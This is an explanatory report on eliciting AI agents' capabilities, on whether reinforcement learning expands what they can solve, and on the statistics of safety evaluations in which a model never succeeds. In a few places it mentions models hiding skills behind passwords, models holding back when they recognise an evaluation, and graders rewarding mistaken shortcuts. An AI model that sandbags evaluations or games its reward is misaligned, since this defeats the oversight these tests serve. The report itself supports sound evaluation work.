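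When an evaluator helps an agent, it helps to ask whether the same help would make sense on almost any task. Correcting a misleading tool description, training the model not to refuse, and reminding it to check its answer while it still has tokens left are all general in this way, but telling it which file contains the bug gives away part of the solution. Other changes are harder to classify, such as an instruction to check every step, which may prevent mistakes on one task but use up the budget on another.

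The evaluator can develop the prompts and tools on separate practice tasks to avoid tailoring them to the test. During the real test, they fix only clear technical faults, such as a tool that crashes, and leave the agent's reasoning errors alone. They should read the failed runs to tell the two apart.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways to test a model for dangerous skills. Developers can write prompts and build tools for a "helpful-only" model, which is trained to help without refusing, and reuse it to test many skills, or they can fine-tune a model for each dangerous task. Taylor and colleagues recommend training on the kind of task being tested as a short-term precaution against hidden skills. They caution that models with password-protected skills may be easier to unlock than models that hold back for other reasons.

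Fine-tuning also depends on good demonstrations. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained on solutions from a weaker model, they often recovered only part of the hidden performance, no matter how many solutions they used. There are no correct demonstrations to train on for a task that no person or model has solved.

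## Does reinforcement learning let an agent solve tasks it never solved before?

Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The agent attempts the task, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the actions in successful attempts more likely. In principle, an agent could learn to solve a task that nobody has solved, as long as software can check the result. But if every attempt fails, there are no successful attempts to reinforce.

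### Why failures alone give no signal

Most of the experiments below use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method. For each task, the agent makes a group of runs, and the software gives each run a number called its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

It then updates the model to make tokens in runs with a positive advantage more likely and tokens in runs with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose one run in a group of eight succeeds. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the success has an advantage of 2.65 and each failure has one of −0.38. If all eight fail, or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group adds nothing to the update.

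| Success probability p | Groups of eight with no success | Average number of groups until one contains a success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 43% | 1.8 |
| 1% | 92% | 13 |
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 125 |
| 0.01% | 99.92% | 1,250 |

A single success can start a feedback loop. If it helps raise p from 1% to 5%, a third of the groups will contain a success, and learning speeds up. The loop works just as well for a run that the grader passes by mistake, so a rare shortcut can become common.

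An agent also uses the same model weights for every task, so learning from tasks it sometimes solves may make it better at a task it has never solved.

### Original models catch up at large k

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known argument that reinforcement learning adds no new abilities. It compares models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after this training, on mathematics, programming and questions about images, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. At k = 1 the trained models were well ahead, but as k grew the original models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead of its trained version at k = 128.

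Longer training widened the gap. These are results for a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 821 mathematics problems that it hadn't trained on:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the model's single-attempt score, but with 256 attempts the trained model solved about 43 fewer problems than the original. A likely reason is that training concentrates probability on the approaches that succeed most often, which makes problems that need an unusual approach harder to solve. To test whether lost variety explains the whole effect, Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as varied as the original's, but it still did worse at large k.

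Lucky guesses could have inflated the original models' scores in mathematics. To check, Yue and colleagues removed the AIME problems that were easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest ones that remained. The original model had solved seven of these problems. Five had at least one sound solution, and one was unclear. The trained model had solved six, four of them soundly. The same pattern appeared in programming, where guessing almost never works.

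Their evidence that training narrows what a model can solve is less consistent. The original model solved 23 of 30 AIME problems, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. If neither model were better, all four differences would still favor the same model one time in eight. In a list of 51 programming problems, the trained model failed four that the original solved, but solved one that the original didn't. Three of the six training methods compared produced a slightly higher pass@256 than the original model on the 821 problems.

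Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the original model's output already contains every line of reasoning that the trained model uses. They measured how likely the original model was to produce the trained model's solutions, and found them about as likely as its own most typical answers. This result fits the idea that training mostly makes existing solutions more common, but the test covered only two problems, which is too few to establish that for the others.

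### Longer training and less familiar tasks

Other researchers replied with cases in which the trained model did solve more. Wen and colleagues found that their trained model stayed ahead when they counted only attempts with correct reasoning, although the judges they used were lenient. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite ProRL, a project that trained a model for much longer than usual. They say the training expanded what the model could solve on two-dimensional letter puzzles, where the original model did poorly.

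Training time alone can't explain the disagreement, because the Qwen model in the table lost coverage as training went on. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) attributes the disagreement to the choice of tasks. In controlled experiments, reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the model had seen little of that kind of task in its original training and the practice tasks were at the edge of its competence. Standard mathematics and programming problems don't meet the first condition, since models see large amounts of both before reinforcement learning begins. The second condition follows from how GRPO works, because tasks that are far too easy or far too hard produce groups with equal rewards.

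Yue and colleagues themselves suggested that agents might be different. Unlike a model that answers in one go, an agent gets new information from its environment during a run.

### A search agent before and after training

Zhai and colleagues tested this with the search agent whose results at different round limits appeared earlier. They started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion parameters, and used 200 practice questions, half of which needed two searches in sequence. They trained one copy with GRPO for 1,000 steps, in groups of eight, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They fine-tuned another copy on one expert run for each of the same 200 questions, which they built from notes on which paragraphs held the evidence. Each version then made 64 runs on each of 100 new two-step questions, with up to five searches per run:

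| Version | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 36.3% | 53.5% | 67.5% | 77% |
| Reinforcement learning | 33.5% | 54.1% | 69.0% | 81% |
| Fine-tuned on expert runs | 27.4% | 48.9% | 64.1% | 73% |

The agent trained with reinforcement learning solves slightly fewer questions than the original at small k but more at large k, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training enabled the agent to solve questions that the original couldn't solve "at any sampling budget".

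The gain of four questions is the difference between five gained and one lost. A sign test shows how surprising such a split is. If training made no difference, each question that only one version solved would be equally likely to favor either version, like a coin toss. The test gives the chance of a split at least this uneven in either direction:

| Comparison | Gained | Lost | Chance of such a split |
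|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning against the original, two-step questions | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Reinforcement learning against the original, comparison questions | 5 | 1 | 0.22 |
| Fine-tuning against the original, two-step questions | 3 | 7 | 0.34 |
| Reinforcement learning against fine-tuning, two-step questions | 9 | 1 | 0.02 |

Only the last split is hard to attribute to chance. It is fair evidence that reinforcement learning beat this kind of fine-tuning on the same practice questions, but it doesn't show that either version can do more than the original. Pooling both kinds of question gives ten gained and two lost. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance with probability 0.04, so the agent probably did solve slightly more questions within 64 runs. Any such gain isn't specific to two-step questions, contrary to what Zhai and colleagues claim, because the comparison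 questions, which need two unrelated searches, show the same split.

The sign test also doesn't account for random variation between training runs, and Zhai and colleagues trained each version only once. A copy they saved at step 850 solved 78 of the two-step questions, one more than the original. The other three gains appeared in the last 150 steps, when the average reward showed no upward trend.

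### Rare successes made common

Even if the gain is real, it may not mean that the agent can solve anything new, because a question unsolved in 64 runs may still have a success probability of 1%. For example, if the original agent succeeds 1% of the time on each of ten questions and the trained agent succeeds 5% of the time, then in 64 runs per question the original will solve about 4.7 of them on average and the trained agent about 9.6. The trained agent will seem to have learned to solve about five new questions, although the original could solve all ten given enough runs.

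The paper's analysis of how the agent changed supports this reading. In 64 runs on a question, the original agent produced 40 different search sequences on average, the agent trained with reinforcement learning (RL) produced 45, and the fine-tuned agent produced 15. The original model could predict the searches in the RL-trained agent's successful runs fairly well, and that agent's reasoning about the results somewhat less well. Zhai and colleagues call the effect reweighting, meaning that training shifts probability towards existing strategies that more often lead to a correct answer. They add that this can enlarge the set of solvable questions only if the original model already uses such strategies occasionally. But by their definition, a question that the original model solves occasionally is already inside its boundary.

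They also read the runs on the five gained questions. In all five, the original agent found the page with the linking name but then repeated the first search in other words, searched too narrowly, or picked out the wrong name. The trained agent copied the right name into its second search. It would be surprising if the original agent never did this in a thousand runs.

More runs could settle the matter. If the original model failed one of the five questions another 299 times, we could be 95% confident that its chance of solving that question is below 1%. Doing this for all five questions would take about 1,500 runs, which would cost little because the model is small and the search tool is almost free.

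### Newer results on agents

In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues made the largest comparison so far. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on several kinds of task and tested them on separate tasks. The trained agents had a higher pass@k than the original models at every k up to 128. This held for three training methods, for two models from other families, and on Terminal-Bench, whose command-line tasks are closer to real work.

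In one of the benchmarks, the agent works on programming problems and can revise its code after seeing the test results. Yue and colleagues had found that the original models caught up with the trained ones on programming problems where each attempt is a single answer. The models differ, so the comparison isn't clean, but the contrast is what one would expect if the chance to respond to feedback matters.

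The advantage depends on how many rounds the agent gets. These are pass@8 scores for the smaller model, trained with GRPO:

| Benchmark | Quarter of the rounds: before | after | All rounds: before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing a grid with holes) | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming with test results) | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL (using software tools) | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
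| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put both versions of the agent in the same situations, halfway through a run, and scored their next actions. The trained agent chose the better action in only 43% of situations on FrozenLake and 47% in programming. When a mistake was inserted first, those figures rose to 66% and 67%. The trained agent also finished more of these damaged runs than the other version did, 51% against 39% on FrozenLake and 38% against 23% in programming. Training had mainly made the agent better at recovering from mistakes, which takes extra rounds. When the round limit varied during training, pass@8 with a quarter of the rounds averaged 7.5 points higher than after ordinary training.

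Recovering from mistakes can greatly improve an agent's chance of solving a long task. In the earlier 20-step example, when the agent repaired half of its mistakes, its chance of at least one success in 64 runs rose from 5% to 92%, even though its first choice at each step was no better.

Zhu and colleagues argue that each of the trained agent's actions is plausible under the original model, but that the original is very unlikely to produce the whole sequence. On Terminal-Bench, the trained model was on average about e^228, or 10^99, times as likely as the original to produce the text of its own successful runs. The ratio is so large partly because it covers the exact wording of runs with thousands of tokens, and small differences in the probability of each token multiply over that length. The original might reach the same result with different wording, so the ratio doesn't measure how much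 less likely it is to solve the task.

The sampling rule may matter too. Zhu and colleagues used top-p sampling with a threshold of 0.9, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least 90% and discards the rest. Suppose a task can be solved only with a command that the original model gives a probability of 5%, while two wrong commands have 65% and 30%. The wrong commands add up to 95%, so the right one is always discarded and p is exactly zero. If training changes the probabilities to 15%, 60% and 25%, the wrong commands add up to only 85%, and this modest change makes the task solvable under this sampler. Neither this study nor the one by Yue and colleagues, who used a threshold of 0.95, tested how often this happens.

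### Hints during training

Several methods try to get training started on tasks where every run fails. The most common is to add a hint from a reference solution, so that some runs succeed and the group's rewards differ. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the model has to find the sum of all bases b above 9 where 17 divides 97, meaning that b + 7 divides 9b + 7. A useful hint would be to rewrite 9b + 7 as 9(b + 7) − 56, which shows that b + 7 must divide 56. The model still has to find the bases, 21 and 49, and add them. After training, it gets the problem without the hint.

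The methods differ mainly in where the hint comes from:

- *POPE* (2026) puts the first part of a human solution in the prompt. The model learns only from its own continuations and never trains on the human text itself.
- *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a second model to write hints. It steps in only when a whole group has failed, and it sees one of the failed attempts as well as the reference solution. The method also scores hints by how well what the model learns carries over to the problem without them.
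- *Off-Context GRPO* (2026) adds part of the solution only on hard problems. On hard problems from MATH, a full prefix raised the average reward from 0.091 to 0.790. A reward of 0.091 means a success in about one attempt in eleven, so many of these problems were not zero-success tasks.

In the earlier estimate u × s, practice with hints raises s, the chance of finishing from a good starting point, but not necessarily u, the chance of getting there alone. The November 2026 paper *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* trained two Qwen models with the first half of each solution as a hint. Far fewer groups failed completely during training, but when the models attempted the same practice questions without hints, pass@8 fell by 27% for the smaller model and 11% for the larger one.

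Their remedy is to store the effect of the hints inside the model. During training, the model answers each question with and without the hint. The software learns a steering vector, a list of numbers that is added to the model's activations on the plain question to make the hinted kind of answer more likely. The vector stays in place after training, when no hints are available. This raised average pass@8 on six sets of problems by 2.6% for one model and 2.2% for the other. Because the same vector is used for every question, it can hold only what the hints have in common, such as a more careful style of reasoning, and can't supply the specific idea that an unsolved problem needs.

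### Partial rewards

Rewarding partial progress is another way to make failed runs differ. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) tested this by training a small Qwen model to produce a particular movie quote, which it initially did about 0.5% of the time. Training with an all-or-nothing reward failed, but a reward for getting closer to the quote raised the success rate to nearly 50%. At the initial 0.5% rate, the model would already produce the quote at least once in 1,000 attempts 99% of the time, so the behavior was not new, although the paper presents it that way. The experiment does show that training can stall on something a model can already do.

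Sun and colleagues ran a much stricter test. They adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the colored tape they carry. They invented a small programming language for the factories, which no model could have seen before, and described it in the prompt. One family of tasks asks for a program that accepts every tape containing a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems.

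That is 12,800 failures in a row on one kind of task. By the rule of three, the model's average success probability on these problems was below about 0.023%, a much tighter upper bound than 64 or 128 runs on a single task can give.

Ordinary GRPO made no progress. Sun and colleagues then trained in two phases:

1. For about 100 steps, the reward was the share of test cases that a program passed. This share rose and leveled off, but almost no program passed every test.
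2. They switched to a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. For some 450 steps, fewer than 1% of programs succeeded. Then the success rate suddenly climbed to nearly 100%, and the model could also solve the test problems, which it hadn't practiced on.

The model could have been learning slowly during the long plateau. Each step contained 48 problems with 16 attempts at each, so even with a success rate of 0.1%, about half of the steps would include a success. Someone who stopped after 300 steps would have concluded that the method had failed.

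This is the best evidence that training can make a model reliable at tasks it practically never solved before. No experiment could show that p was zero at the start, but the rise from below 0.023% to nearly 100% matters under any realistic budget. The same recipe failed on a harder family of Manufactoria tasks, where the share of tests passed rose a little and then levelled off, and no program passed every test.

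### Easier tasks first

Partial rewards don't help if they depend on success. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters a map of ten paths, each ten points long, leading out from a center, and asked it to list the path to a given endpoint. The model never succeeded. Its success rate stayed at zero when they trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning or any of three methods meant for difficult tasks.

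Two of the methods score each step of a solution by how much it improves the chance of success, which they estimate by letting a model continue from that point several times. If every continuation fails, the estimated chance is zero before and after each step, so the scores are also zero. The share of tests passed in Manufactoria doesn't have this problem, because a program can pass some tests without passing them all. Prakash and Buvanesh also had stronger models write the continuations. This produced nonzero scores, but the model being trained broke down and began repeating itself.

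Mixing in easier maps, with five paths of five points, worked without any change to the training method. Two other kinds of easier map didn't help with the large maps. On maps with only two paths, the model learned to try two and give up, and on maps with very short paths, it learned to look up the answer without searching. Mixing maps of all these sizes also worked, so a developer may not need to know the right difficulty in advance.

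A model that practiced only on the maps with five paths solved about 65% of the large ones. This result is especially relevant to zero-success tasks because the model had never trained on a large map, so it had never received a reward for one. The procedure of following a path to its end, going back and trying the next one works on maps of any size.

Sun and colleagues found that such transfer depends on more than the difficulty of the practice tasks. Before the pattern-matching tasks in Manufactoria, they trained the model on one of two other task families that were about equally hard. The model reached near-complete success after practicing on a related kind of pattern, but made almost no progress after practicing on tasks that treat the tape as a binary number.

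In a final experiment, they trained the same model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It practiced separate skills, such as handling a rotating box or adding gravity. On some problems that combined two skills, its success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70%. But the rate stayed near zero on problems that called for a different approach, such as recognizing starting positions from which a ball repeats the same path forever.

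## What can a safety evaluation without a single success support?

In safety evaluations, developers test whether a model can do dangerous things, such as breaking into networks or copying itself to other computers. If the model fails every attempt, they may cite this as grounds for releasing it to the public. The public can then make far more attempts than the evaluators did.

Suppose an agent fails all 600 runs of a dangerous task. By the earlier formulas for a row of failures, p is below 0.5% with 95% confidence, and the upper limit on the chance that k later attempts contain a success is 1 − 0.05^(k/600):

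| Attempts after release | Upper limit on the chance of any success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% |

This record can't support a claim that nobody will succeed in 1,000 attempts. An evaluator needs about 298 failed runs for every attempt the claim covers to keep the limit at 1%. For 1,000 attempts, that means 298,000 runs, which would cost about $3 million at $10 per run.

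### How developers report zeros

Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, searched for zero or near-zero results in documents that eight AI developers published between January 2025 and August 2026. Three of the selected results came with a count, but the counts mean different things. The last column below gives the 95% upper limit on p for a single task, assuming independent attempts:

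| Model | Reported result | Attempts per task | Limit on p |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 0 of 10 runs on one task | 10 | 26% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 reverse-engineering challenges at pass@30 | 30 | 9.5% |
| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 hacking challenges | 5 to 30, depending on difficulty | 9.5% to 45% |

A result of 0 out of 4 challenges represents about 120 attempts, although it looks weaker than 0 out of 10. It is stronger evidence about those four challenges than about others of the same kind. If the four were a random sample, the model might solve up to 53% of similar challenges within 30 attempts each.

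The results that Singh selected from four other developers had no denominator. Microsoft, for example, reported a 0% rate of self-harm defects for Phi-4-Mini, which could mean no defects in 50 trials or, after rounding, four in 1,000. xAI described Grok 4 as below professional level, and Meta found that Llama 4 enabled no plausible catastrophic risk. The search found no suitable document for Mistral, the eighth developer. Singh took one result per developer, so the audit can't show how common missing denominators are, and the developers may give them elsewhere.

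Kaur's preliminary review, *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), covered nine public documents from frontier developers and found only one result reported with exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports some results in a more useful form. In one test, automated attackers try to get harmful help from the model over several messages. The results are given by the number of attempts allowed, and the model passes at n attempts only if it resists all n. The pass rate is therefore one minus the attacker's pass@n, which readers need to judge repeated misuse. In another test, with malicious instructions hidden in material that the agent reads, the model resisted 99.79% of attacks. At that rate, about two of every 1,000 similar attacks would succeed.

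In a later addition about its tests for misbehavior, OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

### When harm is too rare to test for

Even with every count reported, a clean result may be too weak to matter. Kaur calculates when this happens by comparing two possibilities. Either the model produces a harmful output with probability p per trial, or it is safer and does so with probability rp, where r is less than 1. A clean result in n trials multiplies the odds of the riskier possibility by

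[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n.

The Bayes factor is the chance of seeing no successes if the model has the higher of two possible success rates, divided by the chance if it has the lower one. For a benchmark of 520 harmful requests and success rates of 0.1% and 0.05% per request, the factor is 0.77. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should therefore still give the higher one a 44% chance after a test with no successes.

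Now suppose a clean result has to multiply the odds by τ or less to be worth having, where τ = 0.5 means halving them. When harm is rare, the number of trials has to be at least about

n = ln(1/τ) / (p(1 − r)).

Kaur gives these numbers for r = 0.5:

| Riskier harm rate p | Clean trials to halve the odds | To cut them tenfold | To cut them a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 138 | 458 | 915 |
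| 0.1% | 1,386 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 13,862 | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 138,629 | 460,514 | 921,028 |

An evaluator who can run at most N trials can solve the formula for p. If p is below ln(1/τ)/(N(1 − r)), even a clean result from all N trials will not be informative by the chosen standard. With r = 0.5 and a required halving of the odds, this boundary is about one in 72,000 for 100,000 trials and about one in 720 for 1,000 agent runs, which cost $10,000 at $10 each.

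The evidence weakens gradually across the boundary. Its position depends on how much evidence the evaluator demands and how often the safer model causes harm. If the safer model never causes harm (r = 0), the boundary for 1,000 runs drops to about one in 1,400. A clean result below the boundary still gives an upper limit on p, but that limit is too high to tell the two possibilities apart.

Kaur derives the required evidence, τ, from how bad each kind of error would be. If releasing an unsafe model is L times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the odds that the model is unsafe are O before the test, then τ = 1/(L·O). A regulator who starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad needs the number of clean trials in the last column of the table, which is over 92,000 at a harm rate of 0.01%.

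The paper also compares a clean result with a single harmful output. With 520 trials and r = 0.5, the clean result is stronger evidence when the riskier rate is above about 0.13%. This comparison applies only to choosing between two rates. At rates of 1% and 0.5%, one harmful output in 520 trials favors the safer model, because the riskier one would produce about five.

### What counts as one trial?

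Kaur's theorem assumes roughly independent trials. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one of them will probably refuse the rest. A common correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts per template and ρ is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much evidence as 153 independent ones. Kaur treats this as an approximation, but correlation does make zero successes more likely to occur by chance.

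If a human expert attacks a model by sending a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, the whole attack is one trial. For a second trial, someone has to start the whole procedure again without using what the expert learned. Likewise, an agent run with 200 tool calls is one trial of the task.

Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 shows how easily a rate per prompt can be confused with a rate per response. It reports that the model gave a response judged worse than a fixed refusal on four of 328 prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful responses. For one of the four prompts, about half of the responses were harmful. Readers can calculate a rate per prompt but not per response, although responses are what users receive.

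A few trials that distinguish well between riskier and safer models can provide more evidence than thousands that distinguish poorly. In Kaur's hypothetical example, an expert procedure elicits harmful help with probability 90% from a riskier model and 10% from a safer one. If it fails once, the odds that the tested model is the riskier one drop by a factor of nine. A fixed set of prompts with harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 trials, all without harmful help, to lower the odds as much. But if the expert procedure had an 85% chance of eliciting harmful help from the safer model, five failures in a row would lower the odds by a factor of only about 7.6.

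Evaluators can test how well a procedure works by trying it on a model they know has the ability, such as a password-locked model from elicitation research. Kaur calls this a positive control and writes that laboratories often build such models but almost never report their procedure's success rate on them. The control can still mislead if the model under test recognizes the evaluation and holds back while the reference model doesn't.

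### When attempts build on each other

The limits so far assume that every attempt starts from scratch, but a user can save the files from a failed run and continue from there. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate the effect of doing so on a task with k milestones that the agent must pass in order. Suppose the agent makes B attempts, each at a single milestone and each with the same small probability p of success.

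If a failure erases all progress, the agent needs k successes in a row. A successful streak can begin at almost any of the B attempts and has probability p^k, so the chance of completing the task is about

B·p^k.

If the agent keeps its progress, it needs k successes anywhere among the B attempts. There are about B^k/k! ways to choose which attempts succeed, so the chance is about

(Bp)^k/k!.

Both approximations hold only when there are many attempts and the overall risk is small. With four milestones, doubling the number of attempts doubles the risk if failures erase progress, but multiplies it by 16 if the agent keeps its progress.

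To see how this affects an actual record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues reanalyzed a test by Phuong and colleagues in which two Gemini models tried to implement a research paper. Each model made ten unaided runs from the start of each of four milestones, and every run failed. Given such a record, how many attempts can a model make before we can no longer say, with 97.5% confidence, that its risk of completing the task is at most 1%?

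1. If the success probability is p at every milestone, 40 failures in a row have probability (1 − p)^40. Setting this to 2.5% gives p = 8.8%. Unequal probabilities that fit the record equally well have a smaller product, so equal ones give the highest chance of four successes in a row.
2. The chance of passing all four milestones in one unbroken streak is then at most 0.088^4, or about one in 16,600.
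3. If failures erase progress, a streak of four can start at B − 3 of the B attempts. The risk is therefore at most (B − 3)/16,600, which stays within 1% for up to 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185.
4. If the agent keeps its progress, it needs four successes in total. With p = 8.8%, the chance of this is 0.8% in 10 attempts and 1.2% in 11. The same record therefore covers only 10 attempts.

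An agent that retries a failed step within a run also keeps its earlier progress, so it could use up those ten attempts in a single run. A claim that covers 169 attempts under one rule may not cover two ordinary runs under the other.

The gap widens as the number of attempts grows. To limit the risk over a million attempts to one in 10,000, with the same confidence and four milestones, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures if each failure erases progress and about 16 million if it doesn't. Many tasks lie in between, because the agent can save its work at some points but not others. If it can save only after the second milestone, the number of failures needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of attempts, as long as the risk is small.

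### Why testing the parts can mislead

Forty failures of the whole task would be consistent with a success probability of up to 8.8% at this confidence. Forty failures spread over the milestones reduce that limit to about 0.006% for an unbroken streak. The entire reduction comes from multiplying the four probabilities, which depends on assumptions that the test doesn't check.

Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues assume that the prepared starting states are no harder for the agent than the states it meets in use. If an evaluator starts the third milestone on a clean machine with files that someone else wrote, the agent might succeed less often than if it had written those files itself and still had its notes. The calculation also assumes that the agent can't skip a milestone or find another route. Several milestone estimates in the tests by Højmark and colleagues were too low because this assumption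 failed. The calculation doesn't cover an agent that gets better with practice.

Even correct averages aren't enough. In an example from Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues, a task has two milestones and the agent keeps its progress. A hidden condition, such as a user having a software version with a certain weakness, holds in a share r of all series of attempts. Every attempt succeeds when the condition holds and fails when it doesn't.

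If r = 1% and each test starts a new series, the evaluator measures a 1% chance of success at each milestone. A user with two attempts completes the task 1% of the time, because a user who passes the first milestone is certain to pass the second. Multiplying the two measured probabilities gives 0.01%, a hundredth of the true figure. The bound holds only if the chance of the next success stays below its limit after every possible history, including a history of successes, which a record without successes can't be used to examine.

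A limit based on whole runs is much higher but avoids this problem. The chance of at least one success in B attempts is at most B times the average success probability, even if the attempts are correlated. Applying the test's limit to actual use still requires the average to be the same in both.

### What a zero result should report

A reader can judge a record of failures only with details that developers often leave out. For an invented evaluation, a full report might contain these entries:

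| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Runs and successes | 600 independent runs of one task, no successes |
| Interval | p below 0.5% (one-sided, 95% confidence) |
| Attempts covered | Chance of any success at most 1% in two attempts and 39% in 100, if every attempt starts afresh |
| Budget per run | 200 rounds and 50 million tokens; 3% of runs reached a limit |
| Harness and sampler | Shell and web browser, no memory between runs, temperature 1 without truncation |
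| Elicitation | Model trained not to refuse and fine-tuned on related tasks; the same procedure succeeded in 18 of 20 runs with a model known to have the ability |
| Task checks | The reference solution passes; an engineer who hadn't seen it also solved the task; evaluators read 50 failed runs |

The confidence interval is easy to calculate, but its upper limit depends on whether it is one-sided or two-sided. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), a test of attacks on agents that use a browser, gives an upper limit of about 7% for 0 successes in 40 runs, from a one-sided interval, and 2.60% for 0 in 140, from a two-sided one. A one-sided interval for the 140 runs would give 2.1%. To save money, the researchers ran each combination of task and attack only once. The limit therefore applies to the average over all combinations, and a single failed attack is very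 little evidence about any one of them.

Before starting, the evaluator should also fix the number of runs and the rule for declaring a clean result. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that their guarantee doesn't apply if the evaluator chooses these after seeing results. Kaur's reporting template also includes the correlation between trials, the amount of evidence required and how the test cases differ from real use. A clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on the harm rate for a different set unless something links the two.

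The entry for attempts covered is most likely to cause trouble because it connects the result to use after release. In the example, the developer would have to explain why users will make no more than two attempts, or name other protections, such as monitoring or restricted access. If users can fine-tune the model or give it a larger budget, the claim doesn't cover their attempts.

When tests can't cover the expected number of attempts, Kaur recommends saying so and naming the other evidence behind the decision. A developer can also act as if the model had the ability. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced, based on internal tests and expert assessments, that it could not "rule out critical cyber capabilities". This wording puts the burden of proof on the claim that the model is safe. By the model's release in September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that it met the company's Critical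 threshold, and had tightened security and monitoring.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in a test of attacks on real systems, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's models have also improved since Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed all four reverse-engineering challenges in early 2025. Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

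Claims that a model falls short of a threshold still matter in other areas. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) states that none of the three GPT-5.6 models reaches the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement. A developer usually reaches such a conclusion by combining several tests with expert judgment, so no single interval can express the uncertainty in that conclusion. The developer can still publish the entries in the table for each test it relied on.
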